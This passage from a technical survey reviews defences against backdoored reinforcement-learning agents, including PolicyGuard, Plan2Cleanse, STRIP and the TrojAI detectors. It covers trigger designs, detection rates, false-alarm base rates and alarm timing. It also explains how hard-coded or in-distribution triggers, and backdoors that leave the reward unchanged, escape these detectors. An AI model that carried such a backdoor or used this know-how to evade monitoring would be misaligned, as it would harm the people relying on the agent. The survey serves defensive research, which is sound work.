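2. Pass each state and action through a recurrent network, which has a memory. Its output at step t summarises the episode up to that step, and its last output summarises the whole episode.
3. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts the final reward from these summaries. One part of its kernel compares individual steps, and the other compares whole episodes.
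4. During deployment, complete the unfinished episode by adding the remaining steps of a recorded one. Repeat this with other recorded endings.
5. Calculate the posterior variance at the current step in each completed episode, discard the highest and lowest quarters, and average the rest.

The recording can contain 4 million steps, so the exact formula would need a matrix with 4 million rows, which is far too large. Guo and Huang replace the recording with a small set of inducing points, which are learned stand-ins for typical clean steps. They give the number of points as 600 in one place and 100 in their Atari settings.

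The rewards affect the score through training, although they do not enter the variance formula directly. The recurrent network learns to keep information that helps predict the final reward and may discard other details. The detector then cannot distinguish situations that differ only in those details.

The borrowed endings affect only the part of the kernel that compares whole episodes, because the recurrent network reads each episode from start to finish and its summary of the current step cannot depend on later steps. Early in an episode, the whole-episode comparison reflects mostly borrowed steps. At step 10 of 200, for example, 190 steps come from another episode. Detection still improved as the number of endings rose to 64.

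This design lets PolicyGuard score a step before the episode finishes, whereas SHINE has to wait until the end. A system could calculate the score after the policy chooses an action but before the environment carries it out, and so block even a single fatal move. PolicyGuard only detects triggers, so Guo and Huang suggest combining it with another method that corrects the observation, or with a safe default action.

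### Results on patches and opponents' moves

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games, where the trigger was a 3 by 3 patch, and on four two-player contests, where it was a series of the opponent's actions. They scored PolicyGuard only on the first four steps after the trigger, because it took at least seven bad steps in a row for their agents to fail in Atari and at least ten in the contests. An alarm in the first four steps would leave time to intervene.

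They also tested a hard-coded backdoor, in which the attacker leaves the clean policy unchanged and adds a second policy that plays to lose, along with an if-statement that switches to it when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of trigger. A dash means they did not apply the method to that trigger.

| Method | Learned backdoor, patch | Learned backdoor, opponent's moves | Hard-coded backdoor, patch | Hard-coded backdoor, opponent's moves |
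|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| Neural Cleanse (black-box variant when hard-coded) | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

Only PolicyGuard and SHINE worked in all four settings. PolicyGuard's lowest AUROC was 0.766, for the learned backdoor in the ants' Run to Goal game. This conflicts with a later test in the same paper, where the AUROC for this game stayed above 0.85 for triggers of 5 to 20 steps.

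The test steps came from both clean and backdoored policies, so the AUROC for learned backdoors could partly reflect differences between the policies, as it could for BehaviorGuard. This is less of a concern because PolicyGuard scored slightly higher on hard-coded backdoors, where the untriggered play comes from the clean policy itself.

The timing of the trigger could also have affected the scores. Guo and Huang started the trigger with a probability of 0.2 at each step, so about 99% of triggers would begin within the first 20 steps. If they drew the clean steps from whole episodes, most of them came later. Variance may change over an episode even in ordinary play, which could raise or lower the AUROC. Comparing triggered and clean steps with the same step number would remove the difference in timing.

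It is also unclear which policy produced the recordings. Guo and Huang say the Gaussian process is built from the suspect policy's own normal play, but also that they kept the tested policies separate from those used to fit it. A defender with one downloaded policy could fit the process only to that policy's own play.

Guo and Huang report detection rates as well as AUROC for Q-Inception, a newer attack by Rathbun and colleagues. The trigger was a 4 by 4 patch.

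| Game | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.843 | 75.3% | 10.1% |
| Breakout | 0.864 | 79.6% | 9.7% |

A detector that caught 75% of triggered steps would catch at least one of the first four in 99.6% of cases if detections were independent. They probably are not, because consecutive frames look alike and an agent that escapes detection once may well escape again. If a single step is enough to make the agent fail, the detector has only one chance to catch it. The false positive rate is also per step, so a long clean episode would contain many false alarms.

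PolicyGuard still reached an AUROC of 0.837 in Breakout when attackers knew about the detector. In two of the contests, these attackers could not build a working backdoor while keeping normal play good and detector scores low.

### Why STRIP fails on a hard-coded backdoor

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is a method from image classification that relies on the fact that a typical trigger works on any image. It blends each incoming image with, for example, 100 clean ones and measures how much the classifier's predictions vary. When a handwritten 8 was blended with other digits, the predictions varied, but when the 8 had the trigger in its corner, the classifier predicted the attacker's chosen answer, 7, every time.

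STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over several answers and low when it puts most of the probability on one. With four possible actions, equal probabilities give an entropy of 2 bits, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.24 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over the blended inputs and raises an alarm if the average is too low. Guo and Huang applied the same calculation to a policy's action probabilities.

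The method suits targeted TrojDRL backdoors, which probably explains why STRIP did better than PolicyGuard on learned patch backdoors.

Guo and Huang attribute the failures on hard-coded backdoors to there being no learned backdoor for an optimisation method to find. This explains why Neural Cleanse and PolicyCleanse fail, since both search for the trigger by optimisation, but not why STRIP fails, since it only blends inputs and observes the outputs.

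A more likely explanation is that blending changes the patch. A neural network that has learned the trigger may still respond to a faded copy, but an if-statement that checks for exact pixel values will not. The clean policy would then handle all the blended screens, and its outputs would vary as they do without a trigger. The AUROC of 0.482, close to chance, fits this explanation, although Guo and Huang do not specify how their if-statement detects the patch.

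SCALE-UP probably fails for the same reason. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies all the pixel values in an image by factors such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. If the label stays the same for four of the five factors, the score is 0.8, and a high score suggests a trigger. The method needs only the chosen label or action, but multiplication can also alter a trigger patch enough to make an exact check fail.

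The hard-coded attack is more realistic when the defender can't inspect the agent's program. Wang and colleagues used a hard-coded victim to generate training data but rejected it as the final product, because a user who inspected the program would see the extra branch. Guo and Huang consider the same design stealthy because their defender can only query the agent.

Neither blending nor scaling suits a lava cross. Blending two grids could break up the cross or create a new one. STRIP also checks whether many altered inputs produce the same response, but the backdoored agent has no single target action. It may have to turn left, turn right or move forward to reach the cross, depending on its position.

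### What the theory assumes about triggers

Guo and Huang support PolicyGuard with two theoretical results. The first is a corollary based on work by Lederer and colleagues. If a state-action pair comes from the same distribution as the recordings, its variance tends to zero as the recordings grow, because more examples lie ever closer to it.

This can take a lot of data. In d dimensions, a defender needs about 2^d times as many examples to halve the typical distance to the nearest one, which is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. The corollary also assumes that the Gaussian process uses all the examples. With a fixed number of inducing points, some variance remains however many episodes the defender records. In two of the contests, the average score for clean steps was about 0.035.

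According to the second result, triggered steps have a higher expected score than clean ones. But the proof assumes that the network's summary of a triggered step lies farther from the inducing points than its summary of a clean step, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The proof also has a gap. The variance depends on how the inducing points are arranged as well as how far away they are, so a point farther from every inducing point can sometimes have a slightly lower variance.

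The assumption is plausible for a corner patch because clean play never produces one. Rathbun and colleagues also assume in their theory that triggered and normal states do not overlap.

If the recordings contain many similar states, an in-distribution trigger itself adds little to the score. PolicyGuard can then detect the backdoor only if the agent's action is one it rarely takes in such states.

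### A turn near lava and a step into it

Suppose a lava agent has a lava square directly ahead in a scene that appears 1,000 times in the recordings, and it turned away every time. The next table shows variances computed from the exact formula with the same kernel and noise as before. Each action has its own on/off number, so a turn and a forward step in the same scene are √2 apart.

| Action with lava ahead | Times recorded in this scene | Variance |
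|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| Step into the lava | 0 | 0.86 |
| Step into the lava | 1, plus the 1,000 turns | 0.09 |
| Step into the lava | 10, plus the 1,000 turns | 0.01 |

The state is equally familiar in every row. A turn scores close to zero, so a backdoor that made the agent turn at the wrong moment could go unnoticed. A step into lava scores high if the agent has never stepped into lava before. BehaviorGuard would miss this difference.

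The last two rows are a problem when the trigger is in-distribution, because the recordings can include a few walks into crosses that appeared by chance. In Randomized LavaWorld, 20,000 episodes would contain about 11 crosses. According to the corollary, recording more episodes would eventually make the malicious step look normal too.

In practice, the inducing points should limit this effect. A few hundred points represent millions of steps, so they are unlikely to include one for a handful of walks into a cross. Although this approximation weakens the theory, it would then help keep rare contamination from affecting the detector.

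Ordinary mistakes may matter more. If the agent failed 3% of the time, as Ashcraft and Karra's did, the recordings would contain about 600 failures. If most of those were steps into lava, the detector would learn that such steps are fairly normal. The Randomized LavaWorld policies should be easier to monitor because they almost never failed without a trigger.

Even then, the alarm may come only at the final step, because the backdoored agent approaches the cross using turns and forward steps that are common near lava. The recurrent network might flag the whole route as unusual, especially if it leads away from the goal. Otherwise, the system would have to score the final step and block it before the agent moves.

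Memory may also help PolicyGuard in Colorful Memory, where a detector can recognise a wrong turn only by comparing it with the object in the first room. The recurrent network can in principle remember that object.

The network may not learn to remember the first object, because it is trained to predict the final reward. If the clean agent always picks the right object, remembering the first one does not help predict whether the agent will succeed. The network may then discard the one detail that would expose the backdoor. Including some wrong choices in the recording would make that detail useful for the prediction, but would also make wrong choices more familiar.

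Researchers could measure how much the action contributes to the score by taking states that contain a lava cross and scoring each one twice, once with the backdoored policy's action and once with a clean policy's action. If both scores were high, the detector would be responding to the cross. If only the backdoored policy's action scored high, the detector would be responding to the action, which is the kind of evidence an in-distribution trigger leaves.

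### Whether an opponent's legal moves look normal

An opponent's legal moves are in-distribution under Ashcraft and Karra's definition, so the contests seem to provide some evidence about in-distribution triggers. But the detector's score depends on whether similar observations appear in the recordings, which is a stricter condition.

Wang and colleagues chose standing still as the trigger, as a compromise between a move that a human would notice and one too similar to normal play. They note that it rarely occurs in normal games.

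Guo and Huang's triggers are probably even less familiar. They sampled the opponent's actions at random, with 8 numbers per action for ants and 17 for humanoids. If a humanoid's action matched only when all 17 numbers fell in the right tenth of their range, a uniformly random action would match once in 10^17 tries on average. A trained opponent, whose movements are coordinated, might never take an action close to the trigger's.

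Earlier work on the same kind of contest supports this distinction. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat agents that had no backdoor. In You Shall Not Pass, the trained opponent never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim won 99% of games. The opponent was therefore winning through what the victim observed. Its moves were legal, but they produced neuron activations in the victim far from those seen against normal opponents.

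Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or not at all, which they considered outside the victim's training distribution. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. A clean agent can therefore cope with unfamiliar behaviour that a detector might still flag.

PolicyGuard's AUROC of 0.859 in the contests could come from the opponent's odd movements, the victim's response or both. Showing the same movements to a clean policy would help to distinguish these causes. If the clean policy's steps scored as high as the backdoored policy's, PolicyGuard would be detecting an unusual opponent, and would also raise alarms about harmless players with an unfamiliar style.

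## Plan2Cleanse: searching for the trigger before deployment

A defender who already knows the trigger can watch for that one pattern instead of deciding which observations, neuron activations or actions look unusual. Plan2Cleanse, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, searches for the trigger in a simulator before deployment, then replaces the agent's actions if the trigger appears during play. It needs neither clean recordings nor the policy's weights.

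### Searching with the reward reversed

The main version is for systems in which the trigger is a series of moves by another agent. The defender controls the opponent in the simulator and looks for moves a₁, …, a_T that make the suspect agent do as badly as possible. These are the moves that maximise the expected value of

−(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T),

where r_t is the suspect agent's reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. The search looks 10 moves ahead for humanoids and 60 for ants.

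Since the defender cannot try every sequence, Plan2Cleanse uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The tree's branches are sequences of moves, and the search extends the promising ones:

1. Start from a game state and follow the tree to the end of a branch.
2. Add a new move. With a fixed probability, draw it from all possible moves. Otherwise, draw it from the moves that lie closer to the best one so far than to any other move already tried.
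3. Play the move against the suspect agent and simulate the rest of the sequence.
4. Score the sequence by the reversed reward and update the moves that led to it.
5. When the budget runs out, replay the best sequences to check that they reliably activate the backdoor.

The search scores each move by its best continuation rather than the average. If one in 20 continuations activates the backdoor and makes the agent lose 10 points, while the rest cause no loss, the average loss is only 0.5 points. The move still scores 10, so the search returns to it.

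A trigger may work only in certain situations. The defender can start the search from any state, but every new starting point requires another search.

### What counts as finding a trigger

The test for a valid trigger depends on the task. In the humanoid task, the trigger has to make a humanoid fall over. In the simulated radio network (O-RAN), where the agent assigns phones to base stations and sets their power, the attacker's phone has to disrupt another phone's previously stable connection.

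For ants, the loss has to be an outlier compared with the losses from 500 random sequences. The threshold is the median loss plus 4 × 1.4826 times the median distance from that median. With a median loss of 10 and a median distance of 2, a sequence would have to make the agent lose more than about 21.9 points.

Chen and colleagues built 10 backdoored policies per environment and ran each method with 500 random seeds, allowing up to 1,000 episodes per seed. A seed fixes the random choices in a run. The detection rate is the share of seeds with which the method found at least one valid trigger.

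| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Radio network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Radio network, trigger works moderately often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Radio network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The headline gain of 61.4 percentage points comes from the last row. When the network's trigger nearly always worked, PolicyCleanse did slightly better than Plan2Cleanse. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies, so its detections are unlikely to be ordinary weaknesses.

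These rates are not comparable with the true positive rates of runtime detectors, because they measure how often a search succeeds rather than how often a detector flags a trigger. A buyer can also repeat the search with different seeds. If seeds were independent and all policies equally hard, a 73.5% success rate would rise to 93% with two seeds and 99.5% with four. But the results in that row had a standard deviation of 18 points, so the search may fail many times on some policies.

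The random searches give a rough idea of how rare the triggers are. If each episode tested one sequence, a 3% success rate after 1,000 episodes would mean that about 1 in 33,000 humanoid sequences activates the backdoor. For ants, it would be about 1 in 1,100, which explains why random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse on ants.

Chen and colleagues report that Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulated steps to find each humanoid trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For ants, the averages were 384 and 1,296. The humanoid figure is surprisingly low, since 46 steps is fewer than five complete 10-move sequences. It may be the total number of steps divided by the number of triggers found, in which case slight variations of one trigger would each count as a separate trigger.

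### Blocking the trigger during play

After deployment, Plan2Cleanse compares the opponent's moves with the dangerous regions around the triggers it found. It also marks some earlier states on the path to each trigger, so it can intervene before the sequence is complete. When a move matches, Plan2Cleanse simulates several responses and chooses the one with the highest short-term reward. Otherwise, the original policy plays unchanged.

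In the humanoid game, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. PolicyCleanse reached 39.7%, and a clean agent facing the same moves won 47.0%.

Removing a backdoor should not make an agent better than a clean one, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead. Each replaced action uses about 500 four-step simulations, which would help a clean agent too. Giving a clean agent the same planner at the same moments could measure this benefit. With ants, Plan2Cleanse won 31.3% of games, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse.

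The simulations take time, but the delay was acceptable in the radio network. Choosing an action took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and such controllers have between 10 milliseconds and a second to respond. The data rate stayed above 11.5 GB/s under attack, close to the clean policy's 12.1 GB/s.

A more basic problem is that the dangerous regions may not cover the true trigger. Chen and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between move sequences and found that the recovered triggers were still 67% to 79% as far from the true trigger as normal moves were. The search may therefore find other moves that activate the backdoor rather than the ones the attacker chose.

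Larger regions would catch more variations but interrupt more normal play. A region contains every move closer to the dangerous one than to any other move the search tried, so it can be very large where the search tried few moves. Chen and colleagues do not report how often an ordinary opponent's moves fall inside these regions.

### Finding patches in Atari frames

The Atari version divides each 84 by 84 pixel frame into 49 cells and fills in one cell at a time using the surrounding picture. If filling in exactly one of the cells changes the agent's action, that cell gets a vote. After many frames, the cell with the most votes is the suspected location of the patch.

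The patch has to be in some of the frames already, so this method does not search for a trigger that the defender has never seen. In the detection test, the researchers put the patch in about 10% of 1,000 frames. The correct cell received between 70% and 94% of the votes, depending on the patch's pattern.

Some of those percentages are based on very few votes. The plain square received 14 of 15 votes, from 1,000 frames. When the researchers showed the patch to a clean policy, one cell received 9 of 18 votes. They dismissed that result partly because 9 votes are less than 1% of the frames, but the plain square's 14 votes are only 1.4%.

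The next table shows the average scores after each defence. In these tests, the patch appeared in 25% of Pong frames and 20% of Breakout frames. The games were shorter than usual, with Pong ending after one point and Breakout after 550 steps.

| Defence | Pong, patch shown | Pong, no patch | Breakout, patch shown | Breakout, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
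| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Projection | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

Plan2Cleanse performed nearly as well as the best defence against the patch. It never intervened when the patch was absent, so it caused no loss of performance. Larger patches were harder to counter. In a separate Pong test, Plan2Cleanse's score fell from 0.99 with a 3 by 3 patch to 0.75 with a 5 by 5 patch.

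Projection did much better here than in Yu and colleagues' tests, where it cut the normal Breakout score by more than half. The shorter games may explain part of the difference.

### Earlier ways to recover a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification, searches for a small patch that changes the network's output on many images. Chen and colleagues' comparison describes it as requiring clean data and the network's weights, although Guo and Huang tested a black-box variant. It is poorly suited to finding a trigger that consists of several moves or has to be part of a plausible scene.

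PolicyCleanse trains its opponent with PPO instead of building a tree. The opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant, then waits for 50 steps while the suspect agent's losses accumulate. The method requires running the agent and observing its rewards. By combining several seeds, Guo and colleagues correctly classified all 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents they tested in each game.

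*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also treats trigger recovery as an optimisation problem. It starts from a trained policy and a clean environment, and requires no knowledge of how the attack works. To repair the policy, it removes neurons that respond to the backdoor and retrains the policy, so it needs access to the weights.

SHINE (2024) recovers the trigger from the policy's play in an environment where the attacker may be active. It needs the policy's weights to repair it, but no clean data. The Plan2Cleanse team left SHINE out of their comparison because they could not reproduce its published Atari results, even after running the official code and corresponding with SHINE's first author.

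### Inspecting the policy without finding the trigger

A buyer can also look for signs of a backdoor in the policy itself. In the TrojAI competition, teams submitted programs that estimated each policy's probability of containing a backdoor.

The plain LavaWorld trigger multiplied the observed numbers by one constant and added another. Reese and colleagues analyse the detectors from the Randomized LavaWorld round and two later rounds, which all used in-distribution triggers, but leave out plain LavaWorld.

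| Round | Policies | Detectors included | Average AUROC | Highest team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.981 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

These scores are for whole policies rather than episodes. They show that a backdoor with an in-distribution trigger can still leave traces in the policy, but the averages overstate how well the detectors performed overall because they exclude those below a performance threshold. Teams could also submit a new version about every 12 hours, which allowed them to adjust their detectors to the hidden test policies.

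The teams also had training examples that a buyer would lack. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains that most rounds supplied policies labelled as clean or backdoored. In Randomized LavaWorld, the backdoored policies all responded to the same kind of cross, so a detector trained on them might not recognise a backdoor that responds to another arrangement of lava.

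Better-trained policies also tended to be harder to classify. In Colorful Memory, the detectors were correct about 95% of the time for policies with lower average rewards and 85% for those with higher rewards. For one policy, only 5 of the 17 detectors classified it correctly.

Acharya and colleagues built a classifier that examines how policies evaluate observations, and it also learns from labelled agents. Acharya and two co-authors belonged to the SRI team in TrojAI. The four detectors entered as TrinitySRITrojAI averaged 0.979 in the randomized round, but they may have used a different method.

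Even without revealing the trigger, offline inspection could tell a buyer which policies are worth searching.

### Whether a search would find a lava cross

Chen and colleagues did not test Plan2Cleanse on scenery triggers. To adapt it to a lava game, the defender would let the search place lava squares instead of choosing an opponent's moves.

Tree search works well when a partial match to the trigger already lowers the agent's reward. This probably happened in the humanoid game, where random search succeeded from 3% of seeds and guided search from nearly all of them. Moves similar to the trigger presumably made the agent stumble, and the search could use the drop in reward to choose which moves to try next.

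A lava cross may give no such warning. In TrojAI's lava games, an agent that reaches the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/T, where T is the maximum number of steps, and otherwise earns nothing. If four squares of the cross have no effect on the agent, placing them gives the search no information. If they slow the agent down, each extra step lowers its reward by only 0.009 when T is 100. Ordinary detours around lava can lower the reward by more than that, so the search would have to compare layouts that differ by a single square.

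Partial matches to the trigger give a search small clues, but the attacker can make them less useful with the near-miss training that Ashcraft and colleagues used against false firings.

But the defender may not need guidance, since 10,000 random layouts would probably include several crosses. A defender could also deliberately test compact shapes. Trying all 126 arrangements of five lava squares in a 3 by 3 block, each in 20 layouts, would take 2,520 episodes.

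A suspected trigger would be easy to check because the Randomized LavaWorld policies almost never fail in ordinary play. The defender could replay a layout in which the agent walked into lava, removing a different one of the cross's five squares each time. If the agent went to the goal every time, the cross would be the likely trigger.

The search becomes much harder if the attacker spreads the squares out. Five squares can be arranged in a 7 by 7 field of view in about 1.9 million ways. In Colorful Memory, a defender could try every Room Trigger, but the End Trigger has about 10 million possible colourings. If the agent responded only to the exact pattern, an unguided search would need about 5 million attempts on average. If it also responded to similar patterns, the defender could start from one of those and change one square at a time.

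The moving blocks in Safety Gymnasium are probably a better fit for Plan2Cleanse. The defender could steer them much as it would steer an opponent, and blocks close to their trigger positions may already affect how the car drives.

The Atari method would not transfer directly to the lava cross. If each cell were one grid square, removing any of the cross's five squares might change the agent's action. The method discards frames in which more than one cell has this effect, so it could throw out the frames that reveal the trigger. Removing lava can also change a clean agent's action for good reasons.

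Finding the cross before deployment would make runtime detection much simpler. A program could check for its five squares at every step and raise an alarm as soon as they came into view, before the agent turned towards them. The alarm would not depend on the cross being unusual or the agent's actions changing.

A planner that chooses the replacement action by searching four or five steps ahead usually cannot reach the goal in a lava game. Under the reward formula above, walking into lava and staying safe would then both score zero, so the scores would not steer the planner away from lava. The defender could add a penalty for lava, and would also need to give the simulator the parts of the grid that the agent cannot see.

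### When the reward does not show the harm

Plan2Cleanse's search depends on the trigger causing a measurable loss. In the radio network, detection was harder for phones close to a base station because their strong signals masked the trigger's effect.

Chen and colleagues repeated the ant and humanoid tests with a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, instead of at every step. The detection rate stayed close to 100%. They do not explain how a search of 10 humanoid moves gets any reward signal when the game usually lasts longer. The simulations may have continued past those moves.

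A search for low rewards cannot detect a backdoor that leaves the reward unchanged. Suppose two paths around the lava are equally long, and the trigger makes the agent take the one that passes a place the attacker has chosen. The agent still reaches the goal at the same step and earns the same reward.

Chen and colleagues suggest that defenders can define their own signs of failure, such as a fall or a lost connection. This works for harms they can anticipate. But the defender Vyas and colleagues describe does not know what the backdoor would make the agent do, so may not think to penalise a particular path.

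Searching for changes in the agent's actions would not require a reward, but a good agent also changes its actions whenever the lava moves. To tell a harmful change from a sensible one, the defender would need a trusted policy for comparison or a rule for what the agent should do.

The existing scenery testbeds cannot show how serious this limitation is, because all of Ashcraft and colleagues' triggers reduce the ordinary reward. It would be useful to add a trigger that sends the agent along a different but equally short path to the goal.

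## How the detection rates compare under realistic triggers

Of the five defences, only the neuron counter has a published detection rate for an in-distribution trigger made of scenery. The table compares all five.

| | Projection | Neuron counter | BehaviorGuard | PolicyGuard | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal watched | Observations | Neuron activations | Action probabilities | State and action together | Reward lost during a search |
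| Access needed | Control of the policy's input | Network internals | Action probabilities | Chosen actions | Chosen actions and rewards, in a simulator |
| Level of detection | None (it alters every observation) | Episode | Episode for alarms, step for overrides | Step | Policy before deployment, opponent's move afterwards |
| Triggers tested | Patches, missing brick, false radio readings | Lava cross | Patches, textures, opponent's moves | Patches, opponent's moves | Patches, opponent's moves, radio signals |
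| Main result | Restores the Breakout score against a patch but not a missing brick | 92% true and 3% false positives | 88–92% true positives at 1% false positives in two-player contests | Average AUROC of 0.86 | Finds a trigger from 74% to 99.7% of random seeds |
| Clean data needed | Up to 36,864 observations | 10,000 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 20,000 episodes | None |
| In-distribution scenery tested | No | Yes | No | No | No |

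The missing brick looks like scenery, but it does not count in the last row because Breakout cannot produce it.

### Why the main results cannot be ranked

These detection figures measure different things, so ranking them would not show which defence works best. The neuron counter's 92% is a share of episodes, PolicyGuard's 0.86 is the chance that a triggered step scores higher than a clean one, and Plan2Cleanse's 99.7% is the share of searches that succeeded.

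A detector with mediocre per-step rates can have excellent per-episode rates. In Pong, PolicyGuard flagged about 75% of triggered steps and 10% of clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.84. If a system raised an alarm only after 8 flags in 20 steps, and the flags were independent, it would catch more than 99.9% of episodes in which all 20 steps were triggered and wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of clean ones. Those rates would look far better than the neuron counter's, but the alarm could not sound before the eighth step.

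Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform differently at the threshold a user needs. The basic version of BehaviorGuard, without its extra measurement for contests, had an AUROC of 0.84 in You Shall Not Pass and caught 52% of triggered episodes at a 1% false positive rate. PolicyGuard also had an AUROC of 0.84 in Pong, but with a 10% false positive rate.

A search's success rate depends on how long it runs. Chen and colleagues found that PolicyCleanse, the earlier search method, succeeded from 61% of seeds in the humanoid game with 1,000 episodes per seed, and they note that its designers had reported 80% with 3,000. A buyer can improve a search by running more episodes, but a runtime detector has only one chance to catch each attack.

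### How many alarms would be real

Researchers usually test detectors on roughly equal numbers of triggered and clean cases. A deployed agent may encounter a trigger only once in thousands of episodes, so even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Specialists in intrusion detection call this the base-rate problem.

The next table applies the neuron counter's rates to 100,000 episodes. The last column does the same for a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, typical of BehaviorGuard's results in the contests. The middle row uses the estimated frequency of lava crosses in Randomized LavaWorld.

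| Episodes with a trigger | Real alarms, neuron counter | False alarms, neuron counter | Share of alarms that are real | Share at 90% true, 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 920 | 2,970 | 24% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,800 | 51 | 2,998 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

In the bottom row, half of the neuron counter's alarms would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 11,000 clean episodes. Confirming that rate would take about 33,000 clean episodes with no false alarms, more than were used to calibrate any of these detectors.

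Natural triggers in the defender's recordings also limit how low the false alarm rate can go. In Randomized LavaWorld, 10,000 recorded episodes contain five or six crosses, so if the defender allowed only 1 alarm in those episodes, the detector would have to miss most of the crosses.

These calculations treat the trigger as a random event, but an attacker decides when to use it. There may be no attack for months and then several in a day. The share of alarms that are real is still a good guide to what an operator learns to expect. An operator who has dismissed 300 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

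How many false alarms a user can tolerate depends on what the system does after an alarm. False alarms in 3% of trips might be acceptable if the car only slows down briefly, but probably not if it stops and waits for a human.

### False alarms at every step

A detector that scores every step has many more chances to be wrong. PolicyGuard works this way, so at a 10% false positive rate it would raise about 0.10 × 200 = 20 false alarms in a clean episode of 200 steps.

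Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on an even mix of state-action pairs from clean and backdoored policies. In an even mix of triggered and clean steps, about 88% of its alarms in Pong would be correct. If only 1 episode in 100 contained the trigger, and only alarms in the first four triggered steps came early enough to help, the operator would get about three useful alarms and nearly 2,000 false ones per 100 episodes.

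Requiring several flags close together would reduce false alarms. If flags were independent, a rule requiring three flags in four steps would catch 74% of attacks within the first four triggered steps, but more than a third of clean 200-step episodes would still contain a false alarm. The rule would be less effective if flags clustered, because a single unusual but harmless scene could produce three in a row.

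A stricter threshold would help more, but Guo and Huang report the true and false positive rates at only one threshold per game. Their AUROC figures do not show how many triggered steps PolicyGuard would catch at a false positive rate of, say, 0.1%.

### Whether the alarm comes before the harm

An alarm can prevent damage only if it comes before the agent causes it, and the time available varies greatly between tasks.

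In the lava game, the cross was in view for about three steps per episode. Guo and Huang's agents took at least 7 malicious steps to fail in Atari and at least 10 in the two-player contests, such as sumo wrestling. Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout agents lasted 20 or more such steps on average.

BehaviorGuard can start overriding actions at the fifth flagged step, so it could reach at least three of the seven malicious actions in Atari and six of the ten in the contests, but none in a typical lava episode. Since it replaces each action with probability 0.5, it would change at least one of those three Atari actions 87.5% of the time.

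This assumes that BehaviorGuard flags every triggered step. One unflagged step restarts the count, so the wait grows quickly as the detector becomes less reliable. If BehaviorGuard flags each triggered step independently with probability q, the average wait for five flags in a row is (1 − q⁵)/((1 − q)q⁵) steps.

| Triggered steps flagged | Average wait for five flags in a row |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 steps |
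| 90% | 7 steps |
| 75% | 13 steps |
| 50% | 62 steps |

The override would often start in time to help a Breakout agent at a detection rate of 75%, but usually too late at 50%. Yu and colleagues do not report the share of triggered steps that their detector flags, although the recovered scores suggest that the override often started early enough in Atari games.

PolicyGuard has the best published evidence of early detection, because Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after the trigger. In the lava game, even detection at the fourth step would usually be too late.

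The neuron counter's delay is unknown. Vyas and colleagues note that their results do not account for timing within an episode, and they propose future work on how activations change over time.

Unless the trigger takes several steps, Plan2Cleanse cannot act before the backdoor becomes active. It cannot act in time against a lava cross, for example, because that trigger is complete as soon as the agent sees it.

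For triggers that take several steps, researchers should report the detection delay from both the first step of the trigger and the first malicious action. A detector that responds to the opponent's odd movements could raise an alarm before the trigger is complete, whereas one that responds to the victim's behaviour can raise one only after the victim misbehaves.

### What makes a trigger realistic

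An attacker should be able to produce a realistic trigger in the world without tampering with the policy's input. The trigger should also rarely appear while a buyer is testing the policy, and it should resemble harmless scenes. An in-distribution trigger does not necessarily meet any of these conditions.

Ashcraft and colleagues emphasise the first condition, that the trigger be easy to activate. The second condition protects the attacker from discovery, and the third makes the trigger hard to recognise from observations alone.

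| Trigger | Attacker can produce it | Rare in testing | Resembles harmless scenes | Which of the five defences faced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch in Atari | No | Yes | No | All except the neuron counter |
| Missing brick in Breakout | No | Yes | Mostly | Projection |
| Opponent's unusual moves | Yes | Yes | Partly | BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard, Plan2Cleanse |
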